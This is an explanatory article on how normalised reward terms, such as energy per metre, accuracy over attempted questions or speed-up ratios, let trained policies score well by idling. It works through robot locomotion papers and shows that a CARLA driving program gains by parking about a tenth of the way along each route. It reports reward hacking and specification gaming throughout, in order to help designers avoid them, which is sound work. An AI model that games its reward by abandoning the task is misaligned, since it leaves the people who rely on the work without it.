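# Normalised reward terms that a policy can satisfy by doing nothing

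## What a normalised reward term is and how inaction can satisfy it

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program acts, a formula scores the result, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program to make high scores more frequent. Engineers train walking robots, simulated cars and language models this way. The formula often includes one quantity divided by another, such as the energy a robot uses per metre or the share of attempted questions that a model answers correctly. This kind of component is a normalised reward term.

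A program that controls the denominator may be able to bring the fraction to its best possible value without doing the task. A robot can do this by walking no metres, and a model by attempting no questions. Examples come from walking robots, a driving benchmark, merging traffic, graphics-processor code and question answering.

### Policy, reward and return

A policy is the rule by which a trained system picks its next action from what it observes. De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026), in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems*, use the standard notation π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s. After each action comes a reward, which is a single number and usually a sum of several reward terms: one for speed, one for energy, one for collisions. The return is the total reward over an episode, meaning one attempt at the task from start to finish. Later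 rewards often count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

up to the last step. Training looks for a policy with a high expected return. Whether the policy does what its designer had in mind matters only so far as the reward reflects it.

A reward often reflects the designer's goal badly. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines reward hacking as the case where optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward, and gives a formal condition for when a pair of rewards allows it. Proxies are hard to avoid. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of NetHack, a dungeon game that players win so rarely that an algorithm rewarded only for winning learns nothing. Researchers therefore train on the game score. In a 2021 competition, many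 high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Dharna and colleagues distinguish policies that game the training signal from policies that break the intended limits of their environment, for instance by crashing the simulator. An idle policy, which takes the null action throughout or stops as soon as it is allowed to, games the signal without breaking those limits. It is also harder to notice than the best-known case of reward hacking, in which a boat in the racing game CoastRunners circled a lagoon, caught fire, rammed other boats and still outscored human players by 20 percent on average without finishing the race. Anyone who watches that boat can tell something is wrong, whereas a stationary robot can be mistaken for one that has not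 learned yet.

### Why designers divide

Designers have good reasons to put a denominator under a reward term. Raw quantities come in awkward units, and a term in joules can easily swamp a term in metres. Learning algorithms also tend to work better when rewards stay within a known range. Farama's *Rewards*, a documentation page for the driving simulator highway-env, gives this formula for most of its tasks:

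R = a × (v − v_min) / (v_max − v_min) − b × collision

Here v is the car's speed, v_min and v_max are the lowest and highest speeds in the range, and a and b are weights. If the range runs from 20 to 30 m/s, a car at 25 m/s earns a/2. Farama keeps the reward between 0 and 1 by convention, and notes that normalising has helped deep reinforcement learning in practice.

An exponential can also bound a term. A hand-written reward in *Guiding Energy-Efficient Locomotion through Impact Mitigation Rewards* (2025) contains exp(−error²/σ²), where the error is the difference between a walking robot's commanded and actual speed and σ is a fixed scale. The expression equals 1 when the robot moves at exactly the commanded speed and approaches 0 as the difference grows.

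The designer may also want to reward efficiency itself. In an invented example, a cart must travel 10 m and spends 20 J of energy on the trip. If the reward term is minus the energy, the full trip scores −20, while a badly driven cart that uses 15 J and stops at 5 m scores −15, which is better. If the term is minus the energy per metre, the full trip scores −2 and the incomplete one −3, so the full trip scores better. Dividing energy per metre by weight gives the dimensionless cost of transport, a standard measure of how efficiently an animal or a machine moves.

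The division therefore fixes a real defect, but its effect on a cart that never starts moving depends on the denominator.

### Fixed denominators, and a warning about shifts

If the designer divides the cart's energy by 10, the length of the track, the full trip scores −2, the abandoned trip −1.5 and standing still 0. Dividing by a fixed length changes only the units, so every score is a tenth of what it was and the policies rank in the same order.

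The change of units still makes scores harder to compare. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), a study in which an AI agent managed the training of a four-legged robot, warns that comparing total reward across runs with different weights can mislead, because a higher total may come from the change in scale rather than better walking. Dividing one term in a sum has the same effect as lowering its weight relative to the other terms, but dividing the whole reward by a positive constant does not change the best policy.

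Adding or subtracting a constant can change which policy is optimal when a policy can end the episode early. Farama's page describes the optimal policy as invariant to scaling and shifting, but then explains that highway-env forbids negative rewards because a car facing a negative return might do better by crashing early and ending the episode. These statements conflict, because the sign of the reward would not matter if shifting were always harmless.

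Adding a constant to every reward, or subtracting one, is harmless when all episodes last equally long or go on forever, but it can be harmful when the policy influences their length. According to De Asis and colleagues, subtracting a large enough constant makes the best policy end the episode as fast as it can, while adding a large enough one makes it prolong the episode.

Both effects are easy to produce with the cart. Suppose it earns 0.5 per step for staying on the track over 20 steps, and the episode ends immediately if it tips off. Staying on earns 10, and tipping off after two steps earns 1. Subtracting 1 from every reward changes these totals to −10 and −1, so tipping off now earns more. Suppose instead that the cart earns 5 for arriving, which takes 10 steps and ends the episode, while a cart that never arrives runs for 100 steps. Adding 0.1 to every reward then makes standing still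 worth 10, more than the 6 earned by arriving.

Rewards can be shifted safely with potential-based shaping. The designer picks a function Φ of the state, sets it to zero at the end of an episode, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to each reward. Over an episode, these additions cancel except for the starting value, which is the same for every policy. De Asis and colleagues choose Φ = b/(1 − γ) for every state before the end, which subtracts b on ordinary steps and b/(1 − γ) on the last one. With b = 1 and γ = 0.9, the last step subtracts 10. A one-step episode therefore loses 10, a two-step episode loses 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and the same holds for any length, so ending early doesn't reduce the loss. De Asis and colleagues cite a 1999 result that, without assumptions about the environment, only additions of this form are guaranteed to be safe.

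### When the policy supplies the denominator

Division by an achieved quantity (the part of the task that the policy actually delivers) carries no guarantee of this kind. Let the cart's reward term be

−energy / (distance + 0.01)

where 0.01 is a guard constant, a small number that keeps the code from dividing by zero. The cart that completes its trip scores −20/10.01, or about −2. The cart that stands still scores 0/0.01, which is 0. Energy use cannot be negative, so 0 is the maximum. No way of driving, however skilful, can beat it.

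Plain energy has the same maximum in the same place, but few designers would use it as the only term, because it so obviously favours standing still. The mistake is easier to make with energy per metre, because distance appears in the formula and progress seems to be accounted for already. But at a steady 2 J per metre, the term doesn't reward travelling farther, and close to zero it rewards shorter trips. A trip of 5 m scores −1.996, a trip of 1 m scores −1.98, and a trip of 1 cm scores −1.

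The simplest protection is a denominator that the policy cannot change. In *Fast and Efficient Locomotion via Learned Gait Transitions*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a 15 kg four-legged robot with a cost-of-transport energy penalty, but divided by the commanded speed instead of the robot's actual speed. They also divided the speed error by the commanded speed, so a robot that stands still when commanded to walk has a relative error of 1 and receives the full speed penalty. With their weights (a bonus of 3 per step for staying upright, 1 for the speed penalty and 0.37 for the energy penalty), standing earns at most 2 per step, while their trained controller, with an average cost of transport of 0.84 and almost no speed error, earns about 2.7 (own arithmetic).

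### The guard constant and zero over zero

Without the 0.01 in the cart's formula, the idle score is 0/0, which is undefined. Many numerical libraries return "not a number", which can spread through the calculation and ruin the update. Plain Python stops with an error. A programmer will probably add a special case to prevent these failures, and the value it returns then determines whether the cart has an incentive to move. If it returns 0, idling is the best policy. If it returns −2, the cart has no reason to prefer moving or standing. If it returns −100, idling is heavily penalised.

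The guard constant is one such choice, and it gives an idle policy a score of 0 only because the numerator is zero at rest. Real machines often use energy even when the policy does nothing. A legged robot, for example, may need motor torque merely to stay upright. If the cart used 1 J per episode at rest, its idle score would drop from 0 to −1/0.01, or −100. Idling scores higher than the full trip when the energy used at rest is below 0.02 J, and lower when it is above. The same reward formula can therefore favour idling on one machine and moving on another. Dharna and colleagues draw a similar lesson from CoastRunners, where the trap depended on the layout of the targets. They conclude that one has to study the environment along with the reward function.

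The ratio also heavily penalises policies that are still learning to drive. A cart early in training may jerk back and forth, burn 5 J and end up 5 cm from where it started, which scores −5/0.06, or about −83. Covering 2.5 m on the same 5 J would raise the score to about −2, the same as competent driving, but the cart hasn't yet learned to do that. It can already score 0 by standing still. Once a cart can cover 10 m, it has little incentive to travel less, since cutting a metre from the trip improves the score by only about 0.0002.

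This may explain the order of training in *Learning Human-like Locomotion Based on Biological Actuation and Rewards* (2024), which trained a simulated human body in two stages. The first stage ran to convergence on an energy reward calculated at every step, which helped the body keep its balance over several steps. The second stage switched to cost of transport, measured as energy per unit distance and calculated once at the end of each episode, much as for the cart. The stated purpose of the switch was to encourage longer distances for the same energy, which is reasonable to expect from the ratio when the body can already walk.

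### Three forms of the fault

Energy per metre divides a penalised quantity by the amount achieved. The same fault appears in an average over only the cases the policy attempts, and in a ratio of a baseline's penalised quantity to the policy's own. To illustrate the average, suppose the cart has ten deliveries and its score is the share of attempted deliveries that arrive on time. To illustrate the ratio, suppose the cart's energy use is compared with the 20 J that a reference controller needs for the trip, and that good driving uses 16 J.

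| Form | Term for the cart | Job done | Cart idle | Idle, no guard constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per unit achieved | −energy / (metres + 0.01) | −20/10.01 ≈ −2 | 0 | 0/0 |
| Average over cases taken on | on time / (attempted + 0.01) | 8/10.01 ≈ 0.8 | 0 | 0/0 |
| Baseline over own cost | 20 / (energy + 0.01) | 20/16.01 ≈ 1.25 | 2,000 | 20/0 |

The idle scores differ a good deal. In the average, the guard constant gives a cart that refuses every delivery the worst possible score. But a cart that attempts only the easiest delivery and skips the other nine scores 1/1.01, or 0.99, against 0.8 for the cart that tried all ten, so the average still favours near-idleness. Accuracy over attempted questions and the mean speed of moving traffic are both averages of this kind. If the average measures something bad, such as mean delay per delivery, refusing everything gives a delay of 0 and complete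 idleness is best again.

When a reward divides a baseline by the policy's own cost, its maximum can be far above any score the policy could get by doing the task. Cutting energy use by a fifth raises the cart's score from 1 to 1.25, while doing nothing raises it to 2,000. That 2,000 is 20 divided by the guard constant, so a more cautious choice of 0.001 would have raised it to 20,000. Speed-up over a reference program, a common reward for training models to write fast code, has this form.

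### Idling as optimum, as trap and as the right answer

A policy that does nothing after training does not by itself prove that the reward is bad. But when energy per metre is the only reward term and the cart uses no energy at rest, staying idle is optimal, so a better learning algorithm would only find the idle policy more reliably.

If reaching the 10 m mark also earns a bonus of 5, the full trip scores about 3 and idling still scores 0. The reward now ranks the two correctly, though in general this depends on the weights. The cart may still end up idling, because until some attempt reaches the mark, every attempt earns only penalties and each update pushes the policy towards less movement. Idling is then a local optimum, where small changes to the policy lower the score although a large change would raise it substantially.

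Continuous Mountain Car, a standard test problem, has this structure without any division. A weak car in a valley must rock back and forth to gain enough momentum to climb a hill. As *GEP-PG* (2018) explains, the car earns 100 at the goal and loses 0.1 times the square of its acceleration at every step. Until it reaches the goal, the policy that loses least is not to accelerate, so learning succeeds only if the car gets there soon enough. In *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* (2019), training ended either at the goal or at a standstill at the bottom of the valley. In *MAP Propagation Algorithm* (2020), the baseline method never learned to reach the goal if it missed it in the first several episodes, even with more random exploration or a bonus for varied actions. With the same reward, runs that happened to reach the goal early later scored above 90.

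Yang and colleagues had the same problem with their four-legged robot. As a baseline for their main system, they trained a single network that controlled the motors directly, and it learned only to stand in place. They had carefully tuned the baseline's reward, and they attributed the failure to a jagged optimisation landscape with bad local optima. The arithmetic above supports their explanation, at least for the main system's reward weights, under which standing scores well below walking.

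The two cases need different remedies. If idling is only a local optimum, the policy needs help with exploration. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) describes a temporary reward for any movement towards the target, which disappears after a few training iterations and so does not constrain the final policy. If idling is the true optimum, that help only delays the standstill, and the designer has to change the reward. Skalse and colleagues note that training often settles on policies that are not optimal for the proxy, so a reward with an idle optimum may produce good behaviour for a while and then fail abruptly when the optimisation improves.

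Standing still is sometimes the correct behaviour. *Towards General and Autonomous Learning of Core Skills* (2020) includes a StandUpright task, whose reward falls with any movement of the robot's torso over the ground, so a motionless robot that keeps its balance has solved it. The robot of Yang and colleagues starts each episode with a commanded speed of zero, and at that instant it should stand still. Distinguishing these cases from the idle cart requires knowing the task as well as the score.

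The robot in *Advanced Skills* falls somewhere in between. Its main reward is for being at the target at the end of the episode, and the penalties it incurs along the way are larger while it walks. The policy learned to wait until the last moment and then run, so the robot is idle for much of the episode but still reaches the target. Whether this is a fault depends on whether the delay matters for the task.

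## Energy per metre: a walking robot that stops walking

A simulated robot can follow a speed command in many ways, most of which waste energy. If the reward depends only on speed, four-legged robots often learn to bounce or to tap their feet very fast, and adding an energy term suppresses both. *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses such a term to make Unitree's Go1, a small four-legged robot, find suitable gaits by itself. The term divides motor power by the robot's own speed, which gives energy per metre, as in the cart example. With a moderate weight on this term, the robot walks and trots, but with one and a half times that weight, it stands still whenever the commanded speed exceeds 1.9 m/s.

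### An energy penalty without a division

Designers can also penalise energy without dividing it by anything. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, did this with Unitree's A1, a robot of about 12 kg. Apart from small penalties for drifting sideways and turning, their reward per step is

R = 20v̂ − 20|v − v̂| − 0.04P

Here v̂ is the commanded speed, v is the actual forward speed, and P is the mechanical power. P is each motor's torque times the speed of its joint, summed over the 12 motors. The first term is a survival bonus, which the robot collects at every step until it falls.

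An idle robot earns 20v̂ − 20v̂ − 0, which is zero at every commanded speed. A robot that uses e joules per metre at speed v draws power P = e × v. For any speed up to the commanded one, its reward simplifies to v × (20 − 0.04e), so moving earns more than standing still if the robot uses less than 500 J per metre (own arithmetic). Fu and colleagues' trained robots were far below this limit, using 30.7 J per metre when walking at about 0.35 m/s, 41.2 when trotting at about 0.97 m/s and 90.7 when bouncing at about 1.44 m/s.

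So energy per metre again determines whether the policy does better by walking or standing still. This is true even though the formula contains no division, because the penalty for ignoring a command grows in proportion to the commanded speed. The reward also rises from the first centimetre per second, unless the gait is extremely wasteful. Fu and colleagues report that the robot first learned to stand still, at around epoch 500 of 15,000, and then began to move.

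The robot collects the survival bonus whether it stands or walks, so the bonus doesn't affect the choice between the two. It does remove an idle robot's incentive to end the episode early by falling. Without the bonus, a robot that stood still under a command of 0.9 m/s would lose 18 points per step. The bonus raises its score to zero per step, the same as it would get after a fall ended the episode.

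Fu and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of the three speeds. When they trained one policy on randomly chosen speeds, it learned only to walk and trot, and it trotted inefficiently at high speed, so they used the three single-speed policies as teachers. Liang and colleagues wanted to train one policy for all speeds in a single run. They found that training with rewards like Fu and colleagues' was unstable, possibly because the tracking and energy terms are negative, and that each energy weight worked only within a narrow range of speeds.

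### Why the designers divided by speed

The first version of their paper, from March 2024, replaces the penalties with exponentials, which are always positive. The energy term is exp(−P/300) for the Go1 and exp(−P/800) for ANYmal-C, a larger four-legged robot, where P is power in watts and both divisors are fixed.

The weight on this term was hard to choose. If it was too large, the robot tended to stay put and ignore the command, and if it was too small, the robot walked inefficiently and unnaturally. Liang and colleagues therefore searched for the right weight at each speed. For ANYmal-C, they trained 11 policies at each speed from 0.5 to 2.0 m/s in steps of 0.1, with weights between 0.5 and 4.5, for a total of 176 training runs. At each speed they kept the largest weight that still allowed accurate tracking. That weight fell steadily as the speed rose, so they interpolated between the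 values to give the policy a different energy weight for each command.

They relate this trend to kinetic energy, which grows with the square of speed. The shape of the tracking reward probably contributes as well. An exponential tracking term is at most 1, so a robot that stands still loses only slightly more reward when commanded to walk at 2 m/s than at 1 m/s, but it saves much more power. In Fu and colleagues' reward, the tracking penalty grew with the commanded speed, and a single energy weight worked for all three speeds.

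Dividing power by speed removes much of the problem. The figures of Fu and colleagues imply a mechanical power of about 11 W for the walk, 40 W for the trot and 131 W for the bounce (own arithmetic). Power grows twelvefold over this range but energy per metre only threefold, so a single weight is more likely to suit every command. The March 2025 revision of the paper by Liang and colleagues uses energy per distance.

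### The full reward

For the Go1, the revised reward is

R = M × [ exp(−|v − v̂|²/0.25) + 0.5 exp(−(ω − ω̂)²/0.25) + α exp(−P/(1000|v| + 500|ω|)) ]

Here v and ω are the robot's actual velocity and yaw rate (how fast it turns about the vertical axis), and v̂ and ω̂ are the commanded values. α weights the energy term. M is an auxiliary multiplier that shrinks when the robot bumps its limbs on the ground, moves its joints out of range or acts jerkily.

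The first exponential falls from 1 to 0.37 at an error of 0.5 m/s and to 0.02 at an error of 1 m/s. The second works the same way for turning and counts half as much.

P is again the sum of torque times joint speed, but here Liang and colleagues take absolute values, because a motor doesn't recharge the battery when it brakes. For a robot that moves straight ahead, P/(1000|v|) is the energy per metre divided by 1,000. A gait that uses 100 J per metre scores exp(−0.1), or 0.90, on this term, and one that uses 1,000 J per metre scores 0.37. The yaw rate in the denominator gives a robot that turns on the spot some credit for its motion.

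With α = 0, the robot bounces. With α = 1.0, it lifts its feet one after another at low speed and trots at higher speed, moving diagonal pairs of legs together. The reward has no term for any particular gait.

The energy term also improved steering. Liang and colleagues commanded 1.0 m/s and 0.5 rad/s, which should produce a circle of 2 m radius, and measured how far the robot strayed from it. The error grew much more slowly at α = 1.0 than at α = 0, and they credit the term with suppressing movements that don't help the robot follow the command. On rough ground, where they trained with commands up to 1.5 m/s, the robot again bounced at α = 0 and trotted at α = 1.0. A real Go1 climbed a 20 cm step covered with paper boards.

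With α = 1.5, the robot's speed drops to zero when the commanded speed is above 1.9 m/s. Liang and colleagues report this but do not explain why it happens.

### When standing still scores higher

The formula gives the conditions under which standing is the better choice. Suppose the command is to walk straight ahead and the multiplier M is the same for standing and walking. Suppose also that the energy term equals 1 when the robot stands still. A robot that tracks the command perfectly then earns

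1 + 0.5 + α exp(−x)

where x is the energy per metre divided by 1,000. A robot that stands still earns

exp(−4v̂²) + 0.5 + α

The first part of the idle score is the tracking reward the robot still receives when its actual speed is zero. This part is negligible at target speeds above about 1 m/s, where walking scores higher than standing still if α × (1 − exp(−x)) is below 1. That is always true at α = 1.0, but at α = 1.5 it is true only while exp(−x) is above one third, which means the robot uses less than about 1,099 J per metre.

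At low speeds, the remaining tracking reward makes the limits much stricter. The table gives my calculations of the energy per metre above which standing still scores higher than walking.

| Commanded speed | Limit at α = 1.0 | Limit at α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | 40 J/m | 26 J/m |
| 0.5 m/s | 1,000 J/m | 547 J/m |
| 1.0 m/s | 4,000 J/m | 1,063 J/m |
| 1.9 m/s | 14,440 J/m | 1,099 J/m |

At α = 1.0 the limit is 4,000v̂², so even this weight isn't safe at every speed. A robot told to walk at 0.1 m/s may earn more reward by standing still if its gait uses more than 40 J per metre. This hardly matters in practice, since its speed error is then only 0.1 m/s. According to the table, though, the reward favours standing most readily at low speeds, but the robot stopped at high speeds.

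### Why the robot may have stopped

If standing was the better choice above 1.9 m/s, and the multiplier was the same for standing and moving, then the best available gait must have used more than 1,099 J per metre. That seems unlikely, because at 1.9 m/s it amounts to about 2.1 kW of mechanical power. For a 12 kg robot, it corresponds to a dimensionless cost of transport of about 9.3, whereas the 15 kg robot of Yang and colleagues averaged 0.84. The A1 needed 90.7 J per metre at its highest speed. Fu and colleagues let braking offset some of the power, so their figures are somewhat lower than the absolute measure would give, but this is unlikely to explain a factor of twelve.

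At 100 J per metre and α = 1.5, perfect tracking earns a reward of about 2.86 and standing still earns 2.0. The energy term alone therefore doesn't make standing still the better choice, unless the Go1's fast gaits use far more energy per metre than that.

The auxiliary multiplier M could close the gap. A robot that runs fast is more likely to jerk its joints or push them out of range than one that stands, so M will probably be lower for running. At 100 J per metre, standing becomes the better choice when M for running falls below 70 percent of its value for standing at α = 1.5, or below 62 percent at α = 1.0. A ratio between 62 and 70 percent would therefore make the robot stop at α = 1.5 and run at α = 1.0, as it did. But that range is narrow, and it depends on the assumed 100 J per metre.

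The robot may also have stopped although running would have scored higher. Suppose a robot that has only learned to stand is commanded to move at 2 m/s, with α = 1.5. If it starts moving at 1 m/s with a gait that uses 100 J per metre, it gains 0.02 in tracking and loses 0.14 in energy. Moving with this gait scores higher than standing only above about 1.3 m/s, and a less efficient gait would have to be faster still, so standing is a local optimum. Under a command of 0.5 m/s, the same gait would raise the reward almost as soon as the robot moved. This explanation fits the speeds at which the robot stopped and the effect of the weight, since a larger α increases the energy penalty on the first steps. With Fu and colleagues' linear penalty, the reward does not fall before it rises if the gait uses less than 500 J per metre.

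Designers can help a policy avoid a dip of this kind by raising the commanded speed gradually. A robot that already runs at 1.8 m/s needs to learn very little to reach 1.9. In the first version of the paper, Liang and colleagues started the Go1 with commands of at most 1 m/s and widened the range only after the total reward had passed a threshold, which they called essential. If they did the same in the revised version and training at α = 1.5 never passed the last threshold, the robot would have had little or no practice with the fastest commands. Its standstill would then be due to missing training and would not be evidence of which behaviour the reward favours.

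A quick way to distinguish these explanations would be to command the policy trained at α = 1.0 to walk at 2 m/s and score it with α = 1.5. If it scores higher than the robot that stands still, the stop was a failure of training. If it scores lower, the reward favours standing, at least over that gait.

### The value at a standstill

All of this assumes that the energy term equals 1 for an idle robot. As with the cart, the ratio is 0/0 at a standstill, and a guard constant makes it 0, which gives the term its maximum value. If the code set the term to 0 instead, standing at α = 1.5 would earn 0.5 rather than 2.0, and any gait with good tracking would earn at least 0.5.

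A simulated robot is rarely perfectly still, and near a standstill the term is very sensitive to joint power. If the body sways at 0.01 m/s, the denominator is 10 W, so joints that use 1 W give a term of 0.90, while joints that use 30 W give 0.05. A robot that stands stiffly therefore scores much better than one that constantly shuffles its legs to keep its balance. Training algorithms usually add random variation to the actions to explore, so an idle policy may earn less during training than afterwards, when the variation is switched off.

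### Resting cost

These rewards treat standing still as using zero power because they measure only mechanical power. In a locked stance, the motors still produce torque to hold up the body, but the joints don't turn, so they do no mechanical work. Real motors draw current to produce that torque, and the electrical energy becomes heat. Animals also burn energy while they stand. Measuring battery drain in a robot or oxygen consumption in an animal would include this energy.

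The speed that looks most efficient depends on whether the measure includes resting power. Suppose a robot uses P = 100 + 50v² watts, of which 100 W is resting power. Dividing by speed gives an energy per metre of 100/v + 50v. At low speed the first term dominates, because the robot draws the 100 W for longer over each metre. At high speed the second term dominates. Setting the derivative −100/v² + 50 to zero gives a best speed of √2, or 1.41 m/s, at which the robot uses 141 J per metre.

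Without the resting power, P = 50v² and the energy per metre is 50v. Walking more slowly then always reduces the energy per metre, which approaches zero as the robot comes to a halt.

| Speed | Energy per metre with 100 W at rest | Energy per metre without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | 1,005 J | 5 J |
| 0.5 m/s | 225 J | 25 J |
| 1.0 m/s | 150 J | 50 J |
| 1.41 m/s | 141 J | 71 J |
| 2.0 m/s | 150 J | 100 J |

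A robot that uses a + bv² watts uses the least energy per metre at a speed of √(a/b), which moves towards zero as the resting power a shrinks. Animals use energy at rest, and their most efficient speeds are above zero. *DeepTransition* (Shafiee, Bellegarda and Ijspeert, 2023) compares a robot with older measurements on horses trained to walk and trot outside their usual speeds. The horses' cost of transport rose rapidly as they went faster or slower than the speeds they would choose naturally.

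Adding a resting power draw to the reward of Liang and colleagues would make idling score lower than walking. With 100 W in the numerator and a speed near zero, the exponent becomes a large negative number and the energy term falls to 0. At α = 1.5, a robot that ignores a 2 m/s command would then earn 0.5, while one that follows it at 150 J per metre would earn about 2.8.

This would create a new fault when the robot is supposed to stand. At a zero command, a motionless robot would earn 1.5, because its energy term is 0. If it crept forward at 0.2 m/s with α = 1.0, it would lose 0.15 in tracking but gain 0.60 in energy, for a total of about 1.95 (own arithmetic), so drifting would earn more than obeying the command. A designer who adds a resting term to such a ratio therefore has to treat the zero command separately.

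Adding a resting power of 100 W would affect Fu and colleagues' reward differently, because that reward contains no ratio. It would subtract 4 points per step from both standing and walking, so the difference between them would not change. But standing would earn −4 per step instead of 0, so a robot that had not yet learned to walk would again have an incentive to fall.

### Robots that stand still for other reasons

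A robot can also stop under an energy penalty that involves no division. Shafiee and colleagues evaluate gaits by their cost of transport, but the reward term they give the same name penalises power alone. They trained 27 policies to cross gaps, with low, medium and high weights on forward progress without falling, energy and peak contact forces. The medium weights were about half the high ones, and the low weights were about one percent of the high ones.

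Fourteen of the 27 policies never moved. They included all nine with a high energy weight, even the three that also had a high weight on progress. The other five had a low weight on progress and a medium or high weight on energy, contact forces or both. The best policy had a high weight on progress and low weights on energy and contact forces, and it crossed every gap in 2,400 attempts.

Shafiee and colleagues justify their label by noting that the robot's average speed was consistent across simulations, so power and cost of transport were roughly proportional. That is reasonable for robots that walk, but the proportionality does not hold for the 14 that stood still, because their average speed was zero. Their power was at its minimum, while their cost of transport was undefined.

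*RL-Augmented MPC for Non-Gaited Legged and Hybrid Locomotion* (Patrizi, Rizzardo and colleagues, 2026) links some standstills to the training process. In this work, a learned policy decides when a robot lifts its feet, and a conventional controller carries out the motion. The energy term is a cost of transport calculated with the commanded speed, like that of Yang and colleagues, but the legged robots still often got stuck in a standstill when the policy made decisions at an unsuitable frequency. Robots that could also roll on wheels were much less sensitive to this frequency.

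Patrizi and colleagues describe the standstill as a poor local minimum, and the size of their energy term supports this. Centauro, their 120 kg robot, reached an average cost of transport of 0.35 on legs. The energy term has a weight of 0.1, so walking earns about 0.035 less reward than standing from this term. At a command of 0.5 m/s straight ahead, standing reduces the tracking reward from 1 to about 0.19 (own arithmetic), a loss far larger than the energy saving.

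A robot can stand still even when its reward has no energy term. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) trains a robot to cross difficult terrain. When the reward was only for following the speed command and avoiding termination, the robot's behaviour remained too cautious for it to cross. Training succeeded only with an added bonus for forward speeds close to the command.

Several reward designs keep the energy term from competing so directly with the task. In *Diversity-based Design Assist for Large Legged Robots*, Howard, Lowe and Geles (2020) used an evolutionary search to design robots about 2 m tall and scored each one by distance per unit of energy, adjusted for weight. They calculated energy from mechanical power, so a motionless robot would have scored 0/0. The search excluded idle robots by rejecting any design that didn't exceed 1 m/s. It still produced a low, splayed robot that moved like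 a pond skater. This robot used little energy but put high stress on its structure, and the score didn't measure that stress.

*Non-Conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning Based Robot Control* changes the learning algorithm instead of the reward. It projects the updates for energy and task performance so that they do not conflict. This should help most where the task reward gives a clear direction. Near a standstill under a fast command, the tracking term of Liang and colleagues is almost flat, so an energy update has little to conflict with. *ECO*, a method for humanoid walking, replaces the energy term in the reward with a limit on energy use. A robot that stands still easily meets this limit, but using less energy than the limit allows earns no extra reward, so the rest of the reward determines which policy within the limit scores best.

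## The CARLA driving score: a car that gains by parking early

CARLA is an open-source simulator for testing self-driving software in virtual towns. Its developers run a public competition, the CARLA Leaderboard, which scores teams' driving programs on secret routes. In version 2.0, a typical program could raise its score by parking about a tenth of the way along each route.

The energy term of Liang and colleagues divides power by the robot's own speed. The CARLA score divides the distance covered by the length of the route, which the car can't change, so the car can't exploit that part of the score. It can still gain by parking early, because traffic violations accumulate with every kilometre and the score does not divide them by distance.

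### How Leaderboard 2.0 scores a route

CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* gives the score for one route as

driving score = route completion × infraction penalty

Route completion is the percentage of the route that the car covers. The infraction penalty starts at 1, and every infraction multiplies it by a factor below 1. The factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting another vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object and 0.8 for running a stop sign. Running a red light, failing to yield to an emergency vehicle and taking more than four minutes to get past a blocked stretch of road each have a factor of 0.7. A car that covers half the route and hits one vehicle scores 50 × 0.6 = 30. If it also hits a pedestrian, it scores 15. The leaderboard ranks entries by their average score over all routes.

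These routes are about 10 km long and full of difficult situations, such as construction sites and turns across oncoming traffic. *Tackling CARLA Leaderboard 2.0 with End-to-End Imitation Learning* (Zimmerlin, 2024), a master's thesis about an entry to that year's competition, reports an average of 93 such situations per public validation route. A car that hits a vehicle in one in five situations would have about 19 collisions on such a route. Even if it reached the end, it would score 100 × 0.6^19, or about 0.006.

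A parked car keeps the score it already has. If a car takes no action for 180 seconds of simulated time, the simulator ends the route without a penalty. Leaderboard 2.0 penalises cars that drive much more slowly than nearby traffic, but it applies this penalty only when the car completes each quarter of the route, so a car that parks before the end of the first quarter never incurs it. A car that never sets off scores 0, though, because its route completion is 0. A poor driver therefore does best by going some distance and then stopping.

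### The best place to park

Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out how far a car should go. They assume that infractions occur at a steady rate along the route. Let L be the length of the route in kilometres and x the fraction that the car completes. Let I be the infraction coefficient, the average factor by which penalties multiply the score in each kilometre. With I = 0.43, the car keeps 43 percent of its score after one kilometre and 18 percent after two. After Lx kilometres the penalty is I^(Lx), so the score is

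DS(x) ≈ 100 × x × I^(Lx)

Progress grows in a straight line while the penalty shrinks exponentially, so the product rises and then falls. Its derivative is 100 × I^(Lx) × (1 + Lx ln I), which is zero at

x = −1/(L ln I)

If this value is 1 or more, the car should finish the route. The value is below 1 whenever I is below e^(−1/L), which is 0.907 for L = 10.295 km, the average length of the official test routes.

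Few programs drive well enough to score higher by finishing a route than by parking early. The infraction penalty at the best stopping point is always 1/e, or about 0.37, and two collisions with vehicles reduce the penalty to 0.36. A car therefore gains by parking early if it would otherwise hit about two or more vehicles per route, however long the route is (own arithmetic).

Zimmerlin and colleagues estimated I = 0.43 for their own car on the validation routes. With L = 10.295 this gives x = 0.115, so the car should stop after about 1.18 km. This distance is xL = −1/ln I, which does not depend on the length of the route. At I = 0.43 the car loses about 8 percent of its score in every 100 m. After 1 km, another 100 m adds 10 percent to its progress, which outweighs the loss, but after 2 km it adds only 5 percent, which does not. None of these percentages depends on how much of the route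 remains.

It does affect how much of the task the car abandons. The table shows my calculations using the formula for a car with I = 0.43.

| Route length | Best share to complete | Score if it parks there | Score if it finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 100% | 43 | 43 |
| 2 km | 59% | 21.8 | 18.5 |
| 5 km | 24% | 8.7 | 1.5 |
| 10.3 km | 11.5% | 4.2 | 0.02 |

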